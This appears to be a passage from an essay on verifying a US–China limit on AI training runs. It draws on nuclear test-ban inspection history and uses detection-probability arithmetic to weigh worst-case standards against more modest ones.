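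If a country attempted a breakout despite the same 32% risk of detection, it would succeed 68% of the time. A government that trusts the estimate of its rival's motives may accept this, since the rival would have no reason to try. To cut the success rate to 10%, monitoring would have to produce findings six times as often, about one every five months. The model makes the cost of monitoring proportional to that frequency, so it would also be six times as high. If the cost exceeded what either country gained from the agreement, that country would not sign.

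In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) warn against designing verification around the worst case. Governments that don't know what a rival can do tend to assume the most dangerous possibility, which in AI could include a rogue superintelligence or an adversary that crosses a critical threshold first. Panda and McKeon also think that people who work on AI too freely mix IAEA safeguards with arms-control verification, in which treaty parties judge each other's compliance using methods that range from intrusive inspections to remote sensors. They argue that the main obstacles in both have been political.

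A limit on AI training agreed between the United States and China would call for an arms-control standard. Each government would decide how much risk to accept, and could reasonably settle for less than a 90% chance of detection if it thought the other side valued the agreement. Requiring every chip to withstand every conceivable attack might prevent a treaty that would have worked.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is less confident that the two sides could settle on a standard. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some inspections were necessary, but each was also an opportunity to spy. Daley stresses that neither number was based on seismology. The governments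 also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Scientists could not have settled the choice between three and seven inspections. Suppose 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors visited some at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three visits would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven a 14% chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 50% and 81%. A government worried about a single test would consider both numbers far too low, while one worried about a whole series might accept either.

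Daley expects AI verification to get caught in a loop. To show that a training run stayed below a limit, a country might have to reveal how many chips it has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. A rival could then learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where its weak points are. The country therefore restricts access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stricter proof, which requires more access. Better analysis tools do not necessarily help, because software that detects a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from the same data.

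Opponents of the test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was technically possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about rock and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. In a debate about chips, opponents could similarly point to a flaw in tamper-evident packaging, whether or not a state could exploit it on 32,000 chips.

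To slow the loop, Daley proposes monitoring equipment that lets the inspected country confirm exactly what it has disclosed. Experts from both sides would also test evasion methods against scenarios agreed on beforehand and report the uncertainty in their results. A group of scientists did comparable work for the later, comprehensive test ban, but it took two decades.

Panda is right that a worst-case standard can be self-defeating, and the 32% result shows that a modest standard might be enough. But that result depends on what the rival wants, and the uncertainty Daley describes will always give sceptics a reason to doubt it. His loop also means that monitoring requires a country to give up some secrecy, so a country that would gladly pay for six times as many inspections might still refuse them because of how much more they would reveal.

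### What a detection goal replaces

Security engineers usually ask how much it would cost to break a device. If breaking each chip costs $10,000, breaking 32,150 of them costs about $320 million, which won't deter a government that values the forbidden training run at $10 billion. To deter that government by expense alone, breaking each chip would have to cost $311,000, and a single reusable key would remove that barrier.

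With a detection goal, the cost of the attack becomes one term among several. If B is the total cost of breaking the chips, cheating doesn't pay when

p > (G − B) / (G + L)

Suppose exposure would also cost the government $10 billion. If the attack costs $10,000 a chip, inspectors need a 48% chance of detecting it to deter the government, compared with 50% if the attack were free. At $100,000 a chip, they need 34%. Making chips more expensive to attack still helps, but nobody has to show that the expense alone would deter the government. An estimate of how likely inspectors are to notice the attack, and how soon, replaces the estimate of laboratory costs. One clever discovery can overturn the estimate of laboratory costs, and it can also overturn the estimate of detection if it allows an attack that leaves no trace.

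A detection goal doesn't supply G or L, which Avenhaus and Krieger concede analysts can often estimate only roughly, if at all. A required detection probability can, they note, stand in for a single state's gains and losses, but it can't do so for several states with different incentives. When IAEA officials tried to use one figure anyway, the American statistician Carl Bennett said they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". The United States and China would probably insist on the same figure for both. If one valued a secret run at twice what it would lose by exposure and the other at 20 times, deterring the first would require a 67% risk of detection and deterring the second a 95% risk. Neither would have any reason to tell the inspectors how it weighed the gain against the loss.
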